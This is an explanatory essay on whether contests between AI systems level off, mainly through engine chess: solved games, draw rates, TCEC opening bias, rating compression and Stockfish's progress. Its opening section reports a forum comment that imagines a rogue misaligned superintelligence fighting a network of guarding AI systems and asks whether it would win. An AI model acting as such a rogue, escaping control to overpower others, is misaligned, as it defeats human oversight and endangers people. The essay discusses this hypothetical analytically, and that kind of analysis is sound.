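# Do contests between AI systems saturate, and does saturation bring stability?

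## What saturation and stability mean in a contest between AI systems

Saturation is when a measured result, such as a score, a rating or a win rate, stops climbing. The best-known case is chess between computer programs, called engines, which are far stronger than any human player. *Asymmetric reformulation of draw rules in chess* (2026) mentions in passing that the top engines draw about 95% of their games against each other. Some people expect other contests between strong AI systems to level off in the same way. They think attackers and defenders in computer security, or a rogue AI and the systems that guard against it, would eventually reach a ceiling of skill, after which neither side could beat the other.

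A forum comment, *Does this imply convergence for rampant AGI systems?*, makes one version of the inference. The commenter imagines a network of superintelligent systems, each of which handles one small subtask and keeps no memory, against a single rogue system that sees the whole task at once. The rogue has an advantage, but the commenter infers from chess that this advantage is finite. The comment argues that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns and cannot overcome a large enough shortage of resources, so the first misaligned AI would not inevitably defeat everyone else if they had more robots and other assets.

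People in computer security voice related hopes, but they hope for a win for defenders rather than a standoff. Mozilla writes in *The zero-days are numbered* that the industry has so far mostly fought security "to a draw", and argues that defects are finite and that defenders can now find them all. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, expect a "new equilibrium" that favours defenders, after a transition that may be tumultuous.

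The argument from chess to a general standoff between AI systems rests on four separate claims: the contest has a ceiling, the result at the ceiling is a draw, the players are close to it, and a contest between such players is stable. Game theory guarantees that chess has a ceiling but not that the result there is a draw, and a high draw rate is weak evidence for the remaining claims.

### Perfect play and game value

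Chess is a zero-sum game, meaning that whatever one player gains, the other loses. Perfect play means choosing, at every turn, a move that secures the best result the position allows against any reply. The game value is the result when both sides play perfectly, and in chess it can only be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017), in *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, credit Ernst Zermelo with proving in 1913 that finite two-player zero-sum games are solvable when both players see everything that has happened.

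The method works backwards from finished positions, whose results are fixed by the rules. One move earlier, a position is a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent. It is a draw if no move does that but some move leads to a draw, and otherwise it is a loss. Repeating this step eventually gives the result of the opening position. Böck (2025), in *Strongly Solving 7 × 6 Connect-Four on Consumer Grade Hardware*, did this for Connect Four, in which players drop discs into a board of seven columns and six rows and try to line up four. The computation took 47 hours on one processor core and produced an 89.6-gigabyte table that gives the result of every position. Chess is far too large for this, and nobody has proved whether its opening position is a win, a draw or a loss, though a draw is the usual guess.

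Poker players hide their cards from each other, so working backwards from the end fails. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 covers such games. Perfect play usually means choosing actions at random in the right proportions, and the value is an average gain per game. When both sides play perfectly, they are in a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. A zero-sum game may have many equilibria, but they all give the players the same expected payoffs, so the game has a single value.

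The game value sets a true ceiling, a level that no player can exceed because play is already optimal. A true ceiling can exist without anyone being near it. In Hex, two players place stones and try to connect opposite sides of the board. John Nash proved that the first player has a winning strategy. The game cannot end in a draw, so one of the players must have one. If it were the second player, the first could place a stone anywhere and then adopt that strategy, since an extra stone never hurts. The proof does not show how to play. As of *Quixo Is Solved* (2020), researchers had solved boards of up to 10 × 10 but had not found a winning strategy for the original 11 × 11 board.

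### Solved games and who wins them

Checkers is a draw if both sides play perfectly, as people expect of chess. Schaeffer, Burch and colleagues (2007) proved this in *Checkers Is Solved*. They used a database of results for all 39 trillion positions with ten or fewer pieces, and searched forward from the start of the game until every line that mattered reached the database or a proven result. Their program now cannot lose, whichever colour it plays. Takizawa (2023), in *Othello is Solved*, showed by computation that Othello is also a draw under perfect play.

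In Connect Four, by contrast, the first player can force a win. Allis (1988) proved this in *A Knowledge-based Approach of Connect-Four*, and James Allen reached the same result independently within weeks. By Böck's count, the best defence can only delay the loss until the 41st move, on a board that holds 42 discs. To force the win, the first player must open in the middle column, because any other opening lets the second player get at least a draw. The first player can also force a win in Gomoku and Renju, two games of lining up five stones.

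In heads-up limit hold'em, a two-player form of poker with fixed bet sizes, the dealer has an advantage even when both players play perfectly. Bowling and colleagues calculated that the dealer would then win an average of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind (the larger of the two compulsory opening bets) per game. Two perfect players who take turns as dealer would still break even in the long run.

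A game's value also depends on its exact rules. The first player can force a win at Connect Four on the standard board of seven columns and six rows, but Allis found that with one column removed, the second player can always secure at least a draw. This matters for the inference from chess to security because every new program adds places to attack, so a ceiling that held for last year's software may not hold for this year's.

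Researchers get closer to a fixed game by building small contests with clear scores. In a capture-the-flag contest, or CTF, the organisers hide a secret string of text, the flag, inside a computer system that has a security flaw. Competitors prove they broke into the system by submitting the flag. Another much-studied contest uses adversarial examples, which are inputs, usually images, that an attacker has altered slightly to make a classifier mislabel them. The change is typically too small to mislead a person, and the defender tries to build a classifier that still gives the right label.

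### What a rating can register

Competitors in most of these fields have no access to the game value, so they measure themselves against each other. The standard tool in chess is the Elo rating. If one player's rating exceeds another's by *d* points, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0. For a gap of 50 points, 10^(−0.125) is about 0.75, so E is 1/1.75, or about 0.57. For a gap of 400 points, 10^(−1) is 0.1, and E is 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

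Two features of the formula matter for saturation. It uses only the difference between ratings, so adding a thousand points to every rating would change no prediction, and no number on the scale marks perfect play. It also counts a draw as half a win, so an expected score of 0.57 over a hundred games could mean 57 wins and 43 losses, or 14 wins and 86 draws. Suppose that 95 games in a hundred end in draws and the better player wins the other five. That player scores 52.5%, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 17 points. The measured gap cannot grow past that until the draw rate falls, however much better one side gets.

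This has happened in correspondence chess, where players have days or weeks for each move and most events let them consult engines. Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, reports that about 95% of games between the top-rated players end in draws, and that elite ratings had stagnated as a result. In 149,731 games between players 50 points apart, the odds of a draw rose steadily with the pair's average strength and levelled off slightly at the top. Part of the apparent standstill among players came from how the old rating system calculated ratings. Glickman built a replacement that lets the chance of a draw depend on the players' strength, and the International Correspondence Chess Federation adopted it in 2023.

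### Four causes of a flat curve

People usually think of saturation as caused by a true ceiling, but a run of close results is not enough to establish one. Bowling and colleagues had a program, Cepheus, play poker against itself in 1,579 passes through the entire game. After each pass, it raised the probability of actions that would have done better. They then calculated that the most damaging possible opponent could win 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game from it. Someone who played that opponent's strategy twelve hours a day for seventy years could not reliably tell Cepheus from an exact solution. Match results alone would have been a poor guide, because the 2009 version of an earlier program, Hyperborean, lost only about 19 thousandths of a big blind per game to Cepheus but would have lost 441 to an opponent built specifically to beat it.

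A true ceiling also doesn't have to show up as draws. If two perfect players take turns moving first at Connect Four, whoever moves first wins every game, so each player scores 50% however long they play.

A test ceiling, the highest possible score on a test, hides any further gain in ability. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) defines saturation for tests of AI models more narrowly than everyday usage does. A test is saturated if the scores of its top five models are statistically indistinguishable and also close to the highest score the test seems to allow. If the scores are only indistinguishable, the test has stagnated. The paper acknowledges that the two are often hard to tell apart, since few tests come with a reliable estimate of their noise or of their highest attainable score. Carlini and colleagues write that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview "mostly saturates" the company's security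 benchmarks, which most naturally means that those benchmarks can no longer measure much further improvement. Anthropic responded by having the model look for flaws in real software that nobody had found before.

A curve can also stay flat because both sides are improving at the same pace. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run as fast as she can to stay in the same place. *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution* (2019) points out that a constant result between two evolving populations can mean either that neither is improving or that both are improving equally. Tests against old opponents can help distinguish the two. If today's attackers beat the defenders of fifty generations ago far more often than the attackers of that time did, the attackers have improved despite the flat curve.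 Opponents from a separate run of the same experiment provide a further check, because the players haven't been able to adapt to them.

Even this check can mislead when strategies cycle. In *Co-Evolving Complexity* (2025), teams of simulated attackers and defenders learned against each other, and the defenders' survival time rose and fell without settling. When attackers came round the flank, defenders learned to spread out. Attackers then switched to attacking in tandem, and defenders had to learn to concentrate. In such a cycle, a side can beat last month's opponent but lose to one from the month before. In versions of the experiment where one side stopped adapting, the other side's development soon stalled. This is one simulated game, and the authors wanted the endless cycling, which makes for good training, but it shows that strong pressure from both sides can fail to produce an equilibrium.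 *Digital Red Queen* (2026) studies the same question with language models, which write small programs that fight inside a simulated computer's memory in a game called Core War, over many rounds of improvement.

Progress can also level off simply because people stop trying, or run out of money or machines. By 1996, for example, the checkers project had finished its database of positions with eight or fewer pieces, but the full solution still looked too hard, and work stopped. An observer in 2000 would have seen a curve that had been flat for four years. Schaeffer and colleagues restarted in 2001 with better computers, recomputed in a month what had taken seven years, and completed the proof in 2007.

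### Three kinds of stability

"Stable" can mean that results no longer depend on small differences in skill, as a high draw rate in chess suggests. The forum comment relies on this sense, because if extra intelligence stops helping, resources determine the outcome. How safe the weaker side is depends on how large a mistake it can make and still draw. *Calculating Ultra-Strong and Extended Solutions for Nine Men's Morris* (2014) notes that in this board game, many positions that are draws in theory are one small mistake away from a loss. An excellent but imperfect player may therefore lose from a position that two perfect players would always draw.

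It can also mean that the ranking stops changing. The ranking can stay the same while every contest is still decisive, if the leader keeps winning narrowly and improves as fast as everyone else. It can also stay the same because the rating system no longer registers differences, as in correspondence chess. If nearly every game is a draw, the ranking may still be unsettled, because a few stray wins decide the order.

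Strategic stability means that no side gains by striking first or by racing ahead. It depends on how much a side gains by moving first and on how the other side can respond, which is also what deterrence relies on. High skill on both sides does not guarantee it. In Connect Four, for example, moving first is a modest advantage between beginners, because the first player will probably blunder it away. But the game has a true skill ceiling, which players can reach with a look-up table, and at that ceiling the first player always wins. The rules of Connect Four decide who goes first, but if a real conflict had the same structure and the sides could choose when to begin, greater skill on both sides would strengthen the reason to go first.

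## Engine chess: draw rates and the openings chosen to lower them

Draws have become much less common in the leading contest between chess engines, the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), even though the engines keep getting stronger. Each season, engines play through several leagues, and two reach the Superfinal, a match of 100 games. The number of draws in the Superfinal fell from 89 in 2015 to 36 in 2026 because the organisers chose starting positions that favour one side. The draw rate alone therefore doesn't show how close the engines are to perfect play.

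### The finals since 2015

The 89 draws came in Season 8, when Komodo beat Stockfish by nine wins to two. My TCEC Experience, a spectator's blog, covered that match in a series of posts that ends with *Season 6 superfinal, games 17-24* (2015). Five of the first 66 games had a winner, a draw rate of 92%. The last 34 games used slightly more unbalanced openings, and six had a winner, a draw rate of 82%. Eleven wins are too few to prove much, but later seasons repeated the pattern on a larger scale.

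Grandmaster Matthew Sadler reports 81 draws in the Season 16 final in *The TCEC16 Computer Chess Superfinal*. Stockfish won that match against AllieStein, an engine that evaluates positions with a neural network. Stockfish has also won every final since Season 18, according to the list of titles in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*.

| Season | Year | Stockfish's opponent | Stockfish's wins–losses | Draws in 100 games |
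|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2015 | Komodo | 2–9 | 89 |
| 16 | 2019 | AllieStein | 14–5 | 81 |
| 18 | 2020 | Leela | 23–16 | 61 |
| 19 | 2020 | Leela | 18–9 | 73 |
| 20 | 2020–21 | Leela | 14–8 | 78 |
| 21 | 2021 | Leela | 19–7 | 74 |
| 22 | 2022 | KomodoDragon | 28–9 | 63 |
| 23 | 2022 | Leela | 27–10 | 63 |
| 24 | 2023 | Leela | 20–16 | 64 |
| 25 | 2023 | Leela | 27–23 | 50 |
| 26 | 2024 | Leela | 31–17 | 52 |
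| 27 | 2024–25 | Leela | 35–18 | 47 |
| 28 | 2025 | Leela | 36–21 | 43 |
| 29 | 2026 | Reckless | 41–23 | 36 |

Leela, short for Leela Chess Zero, is another neural-network engine. Reckless, a relative newcomer, first reached the final in Season 29, which finished in April 2026.

The draw rate fell unevenly. It dropped to 61% in Season 18, was back at 78% by Season 20, and then fell to 50% in Season 25 and 47% in Season 27. Stockfish and Leela played each other in all four finals. *My TCEC Experience* attributes the Season 18 dip to the openings, which were deliberately more biased than usual.

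A wide gap in strength can lower the draw rate too. In Season 12 (2018), Stockfish beat Komodo by 29 wins to 9, with only 62 draws. Part of the latest drop, from 43 draws to 36, may also reflect the change of opponent. But gaps in strength can't explain the whole trend, because half the games in Season 25 had a winner even though Stockfish won by only 27 to 23, one of the closest results in the table.

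### Why the rate fell

TCEC games rarely begin from the normal starting position. The organisers prescribe the first several moves, and the engines play each opening twice, swapping colours for the second game. This game pair keeps a lopsided opening fair because each engine gets the better side once.

Chess engines score a position traditionally in units of about one pawn, with positive numbers favouring White and negative ones Black. According to TCEC's undated FAQ on openings, the normal starting position scores about +0.15 to +0.20, and two strong, closely matched programs that start from unbiased positions at long time controls will draw close to 90% of their games. The organisers therefore use more biased openings at each higher level, but leave those in the lower leagues unbiased because weaker engines on shorter time controls produce enough wins anyway. In the top league, evaluations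 of 0.50 to 0.80 in either direction were common when they wrote the FAQ, and some in the final exceeded 1.00.

By Season 28, openings evaluated near 1.00 had become the norm for the final. Chessdom's *TCEC 28 Superfinal openings book* (2025) explains how Jeroen Noomen chose the final's 50 openings. Some came from the games of famous grandmasters and others from the published collection Unbalanced Human Openings. A helper's script went through hundreds of candidates, and Stockfish and Leela analysed each one for around seven to ten minutes. Noomen preferred positions where the two engines predicted different continuations. Most of the chosen openings score between 0.90 and 1.10, which he describes as "on the edge of a win and a draw". Two of the 50 favour Black.

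A little arithmetic shows why the edge is the right place to aim for. Suppose the favoured side wins with probability *p* and otherwise only draws, and suppose the two engines are equally strong. They tie the game pair if both of them win with the favoured side or if both fail to. One engine comes out ahead with probability

2*p*(1 − *p*).

If *p* is 5%, as in a quiet opening, fewer than one pair in ten has a winner. The share is the same if *p* is 95%, because both engines usually win with the favored side and the wins cancel out. The most informative openings have *p* near 50%, and even then two equal engines tie about half their pairs.

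Season 20 gives the clearest evidence that the openings drive the draw rate. According to My TCEC Experience's *Season 20 superfinal statistics* (2021) and its accompanying posts, the organisers ordered that season's openings from least to most biased. The first 30 games produced 28 draws, and the last ten produced only four. By the blog's running score, 4 of the first 50 games had a winner, compared with 18 of the last 50. The draw rate therefore fell from 92% in the first half of the match to 64% in the second, although the same two engines, Stockfish and Leela, played throughout.

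The results occasionally differed from the organisers' judgement of which openings were balanced. Games 5 and 6 of that match used openings listed among the most balanced, and both had a winner. An opening's bias is an estimate, and a stronger engine can find a win in a position that earlier analysis had judged a draw.

### The organisers' reasons and doubts

TCEC's organisers say they want an entertaining contest. They also argue that if 95 games in 100 are draws, the champion may have won three games to the runner-up's two, which makes the title largely a matter of luck. They are right, because if two exactly equal engines play five decisive games, one must come out ahead, and the score will be 3–2 in 62.5% of cases.

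The organisers also choose openings for variety, because engines left to themselves tend to repeat the same lines. In one 100-game test between leading engines, 88% of the games fell into just five of the standard opening categories. The organisers think a champion should cope with positions it would never choose, and they admit that few engines would choose most TCEC openings. In some of these openings, one colour has no realistic chance of winning and can only try to draw.

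From a balanced position, an engine has to create an advantage to win. In recent finals, the opening gives one side an advantage, so the match now measures how well the engines convert it or defend against it. A draw rate of 36% under these conditions can't be compared with one of 89% under the old ones, and neither figure measures how well engines play chess in general.

The organisers doubt that they can keep the final's draw rate in their target range of 65% to 80% indefinitely. They say the task will get harder as engines improve, and that at some point "something will have to give". They think the difference in style between neural-network engines and traditional ones may keep the number of draws down. That difference has since narrowed, because Stockfish itself adopted a neural network for evaluating positions in September 2020.

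So far, every final since Season 22 has had a draw rate below the target range, because Noomen has been willing to use more biased openings. But the opposite problem, which the FAQ anticipates, has grown. When an opening is too one-sided, both engines win with the favored side, and the pair of games separates them no better than two draws would. Followers of engine chess call such an opening "busted". According to a report on Season 23 from the African Chess Confederation, the final began with a busted opening, and engines had by then improved so much that only heavy bias could separate them.

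### Game pairs in the Season 29 final

Chessdom lists the first 50 games of the Season 29 final between Stockfish and Reckless, which make up 25 game pairs. The first pair started from the Robatsch Defence, in which Black lets White occupy the centre. Reckless won the first game as White in 84 moves, and Stockfish won the second as White in 89. Both wins lower the draw rate, but the pair ended 1–1 and so gives no evidence of which engine is better. In the Owen Defence pair, each engine again won as White, Reckless in 97 moves and Stockfish in 93. White won every game from game 21 to game 30, across five different openings, so each engine won five games and the gap between them did not change.

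In the Steinitz Gambit, an old line that forces White's king into the open within the first few moves, Black won both games. The result again depended on the colour rather than the engine. In other openings the defender drew both games. Those in the Nimzovich-Rossolimo Attack, a line against the Sicilian Defence, lasted 65 moves each, and those in the Bogo-Indian Defence lasted 32 and 52.

Other pairs did separate the engines. In the Old Indian Defence, Stockfish drew with Black in 45 moves, then won with White in 123. Reckless did the same once, in the Keres Attack, another line against the Sicilian. It won with White in 64 moves and drew with Black in 58.

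| Result of the pair | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| White won both games | 10 |
| Black won both games | 1 |
| Both games drawn | 5 |
| Stockfish ahead | 8 |
| Reckless ahead | 1 |

In 16 of the 25 pairs, the result for each colour was the same whichever engine played it. Of the 31 decisive games, 22 cancelled out and only nine affected the score. No opening in this half of the match produced wins for both colours, so the opening determined which side could win, and the engines' play determined only whether it did.

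Some of these ties are coincidence. The favoured side won 62% of these games, and if it had that same chance in every opening, about 13 of the 25 pairs would have been tied anyway. The starting position accounts for most of the individual results, but the games still show that Stockfish is stronger. It came out ahead in eight of the nine decided pairs, and two equal engines would produce a split that lopsided only about 4% of the time.

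Counting pairs of games rather than single games makes the decline in draws since 2015 look much smaller. In Season 8 no opening gave each engine a win, and only 11 games were decisive, so at least 39 of the 50 pairs (78%) were tied. For Season 25, My TCEC Experience's *Season 25 superfinal statistics* (2023) and its running commentary list nine pair wins for Stockfish and five for Leela, which leaves 36 of 50 pairs (72%) tied. In the first half of the Season 29 final the share was 64%. On these figures, the share of tied pairs fell by about 14 percentage points between Seasons 8 and 29, while the draw rate fell by 53, because much of the increase in decisive games came from pairs in which each engine won once.

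One pair of games from Season 25 shows how an engine can hold a bad position. Leela won with White from a sideline of the King's Indian Defence. When Stockfish had White, pawns blocked most of the board, and the engines shuffled their pieces behind them for some 350 moves. The game ended in a draw on move 379, a TCEC record, and Leela took the pair. Chess has many positions in which one side is better but cannot break through, which is partly why an advantage of a pawn may not be enough to win.

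### Draws from ordinary positions

Since TCEC now avoids balanced openings, its finals no longer show how often strong engines would draw from the normal starting position. The most direct published evidence on that comes from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess only by playing itself. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) had it play itself 10,000 times at one second per move and 1,000 times at one minute per move. Because such a program tends to repeat the same game, they had it choose each side's first ten moves partly at random, favouring the moves its search had examined most.

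AlphaZero drew a larger share of its games when it had more time per move. White's average score fell from 51.8% at one second per move to 50.8% at one minute, so its wins outnumbered its losses by 1.6 games per hundred instead of 3.6. Games from the end of AlphaZero's training used less search, and in those the difference was 8.2.

Together, the two trends are better evidence that chess is a draw than a high draw rate would be alone. If chess were a win for White, as Connect Four is for the first player, better play should eventually push White's score up towards 100%. It moved towards 50% instead, as one would expect if perfect play leads to a draw. Tomašev and colleagues are right to draw this inference cautiously, because the two speeds differ only by a factor of sixty and a win for White could be too deep to find at either. Any experiment in which a program plays itself is also limited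 because both sides have the same blind spots, so neither will punish a mistake that the other can't see.

The researchers also trained AlphaZero on nine altered versions of chess, and draws became more common with longer thinking time in all of them. How common they were still depended heavily on the rules. In Torpedo chess, where pawns may advance two squares from anywhere on the board, White scored 56.8% at one second per move and still 54.0% at one minute. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that such variants may also be drawn in theory, but harder to play. A small rule change can matter even more for people, and a contest can look far from saturated simply because its players are new to it. In the first tournament without castling, held in Chennai in January 2020, 89% of the games had a winner. When AlphaZero played itself under the same rule at one minute per move, White scored only 51.3%.

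AlphaZero's results also help explain why TCEC needs such heavily biased openings. The King's Gambit, in which White gives up a pawn on the second move, gave Black a substantial advantage in 1,000 fast games, but in preliminary tests with longer thinking times, most games from the same opening ended in draws. A chess player can draw from a clearly worse position, so a modest bias isn't enough to produce winners between strong engines.

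### Correspondence chess

Correspondence chess provides evidence from games between real opponents, who usually choose their own openings. The sample of players 50 points apart showed only that draws become more likely as players get stronger. Glickman estimated the chance of a draw at each level by fitting a model to a larger set of 392,658 games by 8,976 players, completed between 2016 and 2022. He excluded games that ended by default, adjudication or running out of time.

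For two players with the same rating, the fitted model reduces to

P(draw) = 1 / (1 + 2e^(−(0.353 + 0.570θ))),

where θ is the players' common rating minus 1500, divided by 173.7. At a rating of 1500, θ is zero and the chance of a draw is about 42%. At 2500, θ is about 5.76 and the chance is 95%. Each extra 100 points on both ratings multiplies the odds of a draw, compared with a game that has a winner, by about 1.4.

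The model's draw rate of 95% for elite players matches the reported rate and is close to the organisers' estimate for TCEC, a very different setting. These figures don't measure how good the play is. Glickman writes that strong players find it hard to gain an advantage when both sides make near-optimal moves, but the study analyses results and doesn't measure the quality of the moves. The formula can't show where a ceiling lies either, because its draw rate approaches 100% without reaching it. Two correspondence players who consult similar engines may also miss the same things, so their games share some of the weakness of AlphaZero's games against itself.

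The federation that runs these events adopted a version of the model that assumes an 80% chance of a draw between two players rated 2500, although the best-fitting version gives 95%. Under the best-fitting version, a draw between two elite players would have changed their ratings very little, and many of the strongest players would have been rated above 3000, which officials thought members would not accept. The official ratings at the top therefore depend partly on a decision about how much a draw should count.

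### Human players after a stronger free engine

Draws have also become more common among people playing face to face, though at a much lower level. In *Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes*, Ben-Moshe and Genesove (2026) studied 3.9 million slow games played between March 2015 and November 2023 by players rated at least 1500. They focused on Stockfish 12, a free engine released in September 2020 that was about 130 rating points stronger than the previous version. Engines had long been better than any person, but players still sometimes doubted their judgement of quiet or blocked positions. They argue that Stockfish 12 removed most of that doubt, so players could spend their preparation understanding the engine's advice instead of questioning it.

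The draw rate was 23.6% in the five years before March 2020 and 27.7% from September 2021 onwards. It barely changed during the earlier period and continued to rise slightly during the later one. To check whether the increase came from a change in who played, the researchers compared games between pairs of players who met in both periods with the same player taking White. Their draw rate rose from 29.7% to 34.4%, and about four percentage points of that increase remained after adjusting for ratings.

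The median rating hardly changed, from 1951 before the pandemic to 1928 after it. Elo ratings can't show an improvement that all players share, but draw rates can partly reveal it, because stronger players draw more often. Ben-Moshe and Genesove used draw rates to convert post-pandemic ratings into pre-pandemic ones. By this measure, players rated 2000 after the pandemic resembled players rated 2144 before it, and those rated 1700 resembled earlier players rated 1906, so the weaker players seem to have improved more.

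In the human games, White and Black both won less often, but Black's win rate fell more, by 2.5 percentage points compared with 1.7 for White. White's average score therefore rose slightly, by about 0.4 percentage points, whereas in AlphaZero's games it fell with more thinking time.

The study can't establish that the engine caused any of this. Stockfish 12 came out during the Covid interruption, which Ben-Moshe and Genesove date from March 2020 to August 2021, so there was no normal tournament play with the new engine before the pandemic. Moving the dividing line to October 2020 gives similar results but doesn't separate the engine's effect from the pandemic's. The data also don't include moves, openings or any record of who used an engine. Comparing the same pairs of players rules out a change in who was playing, but those players may have improved for other reasons. If they practised online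 during the break while their official ratings stayed the same, a rating of 2000 in late 2021 would have meant better chess than in 2019, even without a better engine.

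## Engine chess: how far programs are from perfect play

The strongest chess engines draw nearly all their games against each other from balanced openings, yet each new version of Stockfish still beats the one before it. When most games are drawn, match results show only a small part of the difference in strength between two players. Engines still make mistakes, but a better player may win few games against them from the normal starting position.

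### Gains from one Stockfish version to the next

In its developers' tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over version 15. Stockfish 17 then gained up to 46, Stockfish 18 another 46 and Stockfish 19 up to 44. The developers also report how many game pairs the new version won for each pair it lost. The last column of the table gives the gains that Pohl (2026), an independent tester, measured in much longer games.

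| New version | Opponent | Announced gain (Elo) | Pairs won per pair lost | Gain in Pohl's tests (Elo) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 15 | up to 50 | up to 12 | – |
| 17 | 16 | up to 46 | up to 4.5 | 35 |
| 18 | 17 | up to 46 | 4 | 29 |
| 19 | 18 | up to 44 | more than 3 | 30 |

Pohl had version 19 play 3,000 games against each older version, with 30 minutes per game and five extra seconds per move. The three gains add up to 94 points, compared with 136 in the announcements. Each rating has a margin of error of about eight points, so the shortfall is probably real.

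One reason is the way Stockfish develops. Volunteers propose changes, and a change enters the program only if it wins enough fast games on a network of donated computers called Fishtest. Stockfish's *Fishtest FAQ* (2025) acknowledges that a change is more likely to pass if it happens to suit the test openings, so some of its benefit may disappear with other openings.

The pair ratio has fallen from 12 to about 3, while the Elo gains have barely changed. The developers prefer a measure that is roughly 100 times the base-10 logarithm of this ratio, because it hardly depends on the choice of openings. By that measure the four gains are about 108, 65, 60 and 48 points, a much steeper decline than in Elo. But version 19 came about seven months after version 18, while each of the other three took more than a year, so it isn't clear that progress per year is slowing.

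### Openings and time limits

Stockfish's *Useful data* shows how much test conditions can change a result. It compares versions 14 and 17 of the engine, which played 35,840 game pairs under each of four conditions.

| Time for each side | Openings | Version 17's lead (Elo) | Pairs won | Pairs lost | Pairs tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | biased | 165 | 28,889 | 442 | 18% |
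| 10 seconds + 0.1 per move | balanced | 108 | 19,151 | 616 | 45% |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | biased | 164 | 30,376 | 195 | 15% |
| 60 seconds + 0.6 per move | balanced | 72 | 13,475 | 131 | 62% |

With balanced openings, giving both sides six times as much time cut version 17's lead over the older engine from 108 points to 72. The lead shrank only because many more pairs of games ended level. Version 17 won 103 pairs for each one it lost in the slower games, up from 31 in the faster ones.

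The developers also estimate that version 14 would need about six times as much time to match version 17 at the faster limit, and 16 times as much at the slower one. The second figure is an extrapolation, because the largest handicap in the published results is a factor of eight, and version 17 still came out ahead. By this measure, the newer engine's advantage grows in longer games, even though its Elo lead from balanced openings shrinks.

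### How draws compress ratings

Let *D* be the draw rate and *w* the share of decisive games that the stronger engine wins. Its average score is

E = ½ + (1 − *D*)(*w* − ½).

When the score is close to one half, the Elo formula turns each percentage point above 50% into about seven rating points, so the rating gap is approximately

*d* ≈ 695(1 − *D*)(*w* − ½).

Suppose two engines draw 95% of their games and the stronger one wins four of every five that remain. It scores 51.5%, which puts it about 10 Elo ahead. If they never drew, the same four-to-one ratio of wins to losses would put it about 241 Elo ahead.

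A player that never loses and draws 98% of its games scores 51%, a lead of about 7 Elo. If chess is a draw, a perfect player could get this result against a very good engine from the starting position. The perfect player might understand the game far better, yet be rated only slightly higher. The 98% is hypothetical, and we can't infer the real figure from draw rates between engines that share blind spots.

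Recent games between Stockfish and Reckless show the compression. According to Tartajubow's *Reckless, a Challenger to Stockfish* (2026), Stockfish 18 had won one and drawn 59 of its 60 games against two versions of Reckless for the CCRL rating list. Those games alone imply a gap of about 6 Elo, but the list put Stockfish 52 points ahead of the newer version because ratings also reflect games against other engines. In the TCEC final that spring, which used biased openings, Stockfish beat a slightly later version of Reckless by 59 points to 41, which corresponds to about 63 Elo.

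The Stockfish developers report that draw rates from balanced openings approach 100% when top engines have plenty of time or powerful computers. In their example, a match with 19 wins, 2 losses and 79 draws is a convincing victory but a lead of only about 60 Elo points. With results this close, they need tens of thousands of games to measure a difference in strength accurately.

### More thinking time for one side

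Another way to test whether today's engines could play better is to match an engine against a copy of itself that has more time. If the slower copy keeps winning games, the faster one must still be making mistakes that lose games. In 2021 the chess-engine website Rebel published a large set of such matches, played from balanced openings with one to sixteen seconds per move.

| Engine | Approximate rating | 1 to 2 seconds | 2 to 4 seconds | 4 to 8 seconds | 8 to 16 seconds |
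|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 14 | 3700 | +38 | +35 | +15 | +24 |
| Stockfish 11 | 3500 | +88 | +81 | +74 | +54 |
| Fruit 2.1 | 2700 | +121 | +114 | +124 | +112 |

Doubling the time helped every engine, but it helped the stronger ones less, and their benefit shrank as the games got longer. Stockfish 14's draw rate rose from 84% in the first match to 89% in the last. Even so, a copy given sixteen seconds scored 66.8% against a copy given one.

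The samples are small. The sixteen-second copy of Stockfish 14 played four matches averaging 250 games each, and its final gain has a margin of error of about 14 points, so the rise from +15 to +24 may be noise. The games were also fast by tournament standards and ran on a single processor core. On the best hardware, Stockfish 18 can search more than 500 million positions per second, about a thousand times the speed of one core in Pohl's tests.

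Stockfish's developers ran a similar match in which one copy had eight minutes plus 4.8 seconds per move and the other had an eighth of that. The copy with more time won 561 games, drew 434 and lost 5, a lead of 218 Elo. That is about 73 points for each doubling of time, roughly twice what Rebel found for Stockfish 14 at its fastest settings. The developers don't say which version of Stockfish they used, and an older one would explain the difference.

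Part of the decline in these figures comes from draws rather than from the search itself. In another of the developers' tests, a 20% difference in thinking time produced a gap of 28 to 39 Elo for every major version from 5 to 17.1, with no steady fall. Only about half of those games ended in draws, so differences in strength could show up more in the ratings. But the evidence is mixed. In a separate test with very fast games, the gap produced by the same time difference shrank from 33–38 Elo for version 7 to about 25 for version 15.

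Each extra half-move of search depth adds less strength, at least in fast tests. A half-move is one player's turn, and Stockfish uses it as the unit of nominal search depth. Increasing the depth from seven to eight added 191 Elo, while increasing it from seventeen to eighteen added only 52.

People have extrapolated such results to a ceiling before. According to Rebel, some people in the 1990s predicted that every game would be a draw once engines searched 14 half-moves ahead. By 2021 Stockfish 14 searched an average of 28 half-moves ahead on one core and still lost to copies of itself with more time. A contributor to the forum thread *Doubling of time control* (2016) put the ceiling at a CCRL rating of 3700 to 3800, where the engine Komodo would gain nothing from extra time and would draw every game against itself. This forecast has held up better. Reckless was rated 3612 on CCRL's slower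 list in March 2026, and 59 draws in 60 games is close to what the forecast implies for balanced openings.

### The neural network of 2020

The largest recent jump in engine strength came from a change in how Stockfish judges positions. Until 2020, it used a formula built from hand-written rules about factors such as material and king safety. Version 12 added a small neural network, which programmers had first developed for the Japanese board game shogi. The network is fast because each move changes only a few of its inputs, so the engine can update the previous calculation instead of starting again.

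Stockfish's developers credited the gain of about 130 Elo to the network and related tuning. In a 49,862-game test shortly before the release, which a contributor posted in *Why not yet a Stockfish 12 release* (2020), the new engine won 20,008 games and lost 2,129. The margin of error on its lead was about two Elo points.

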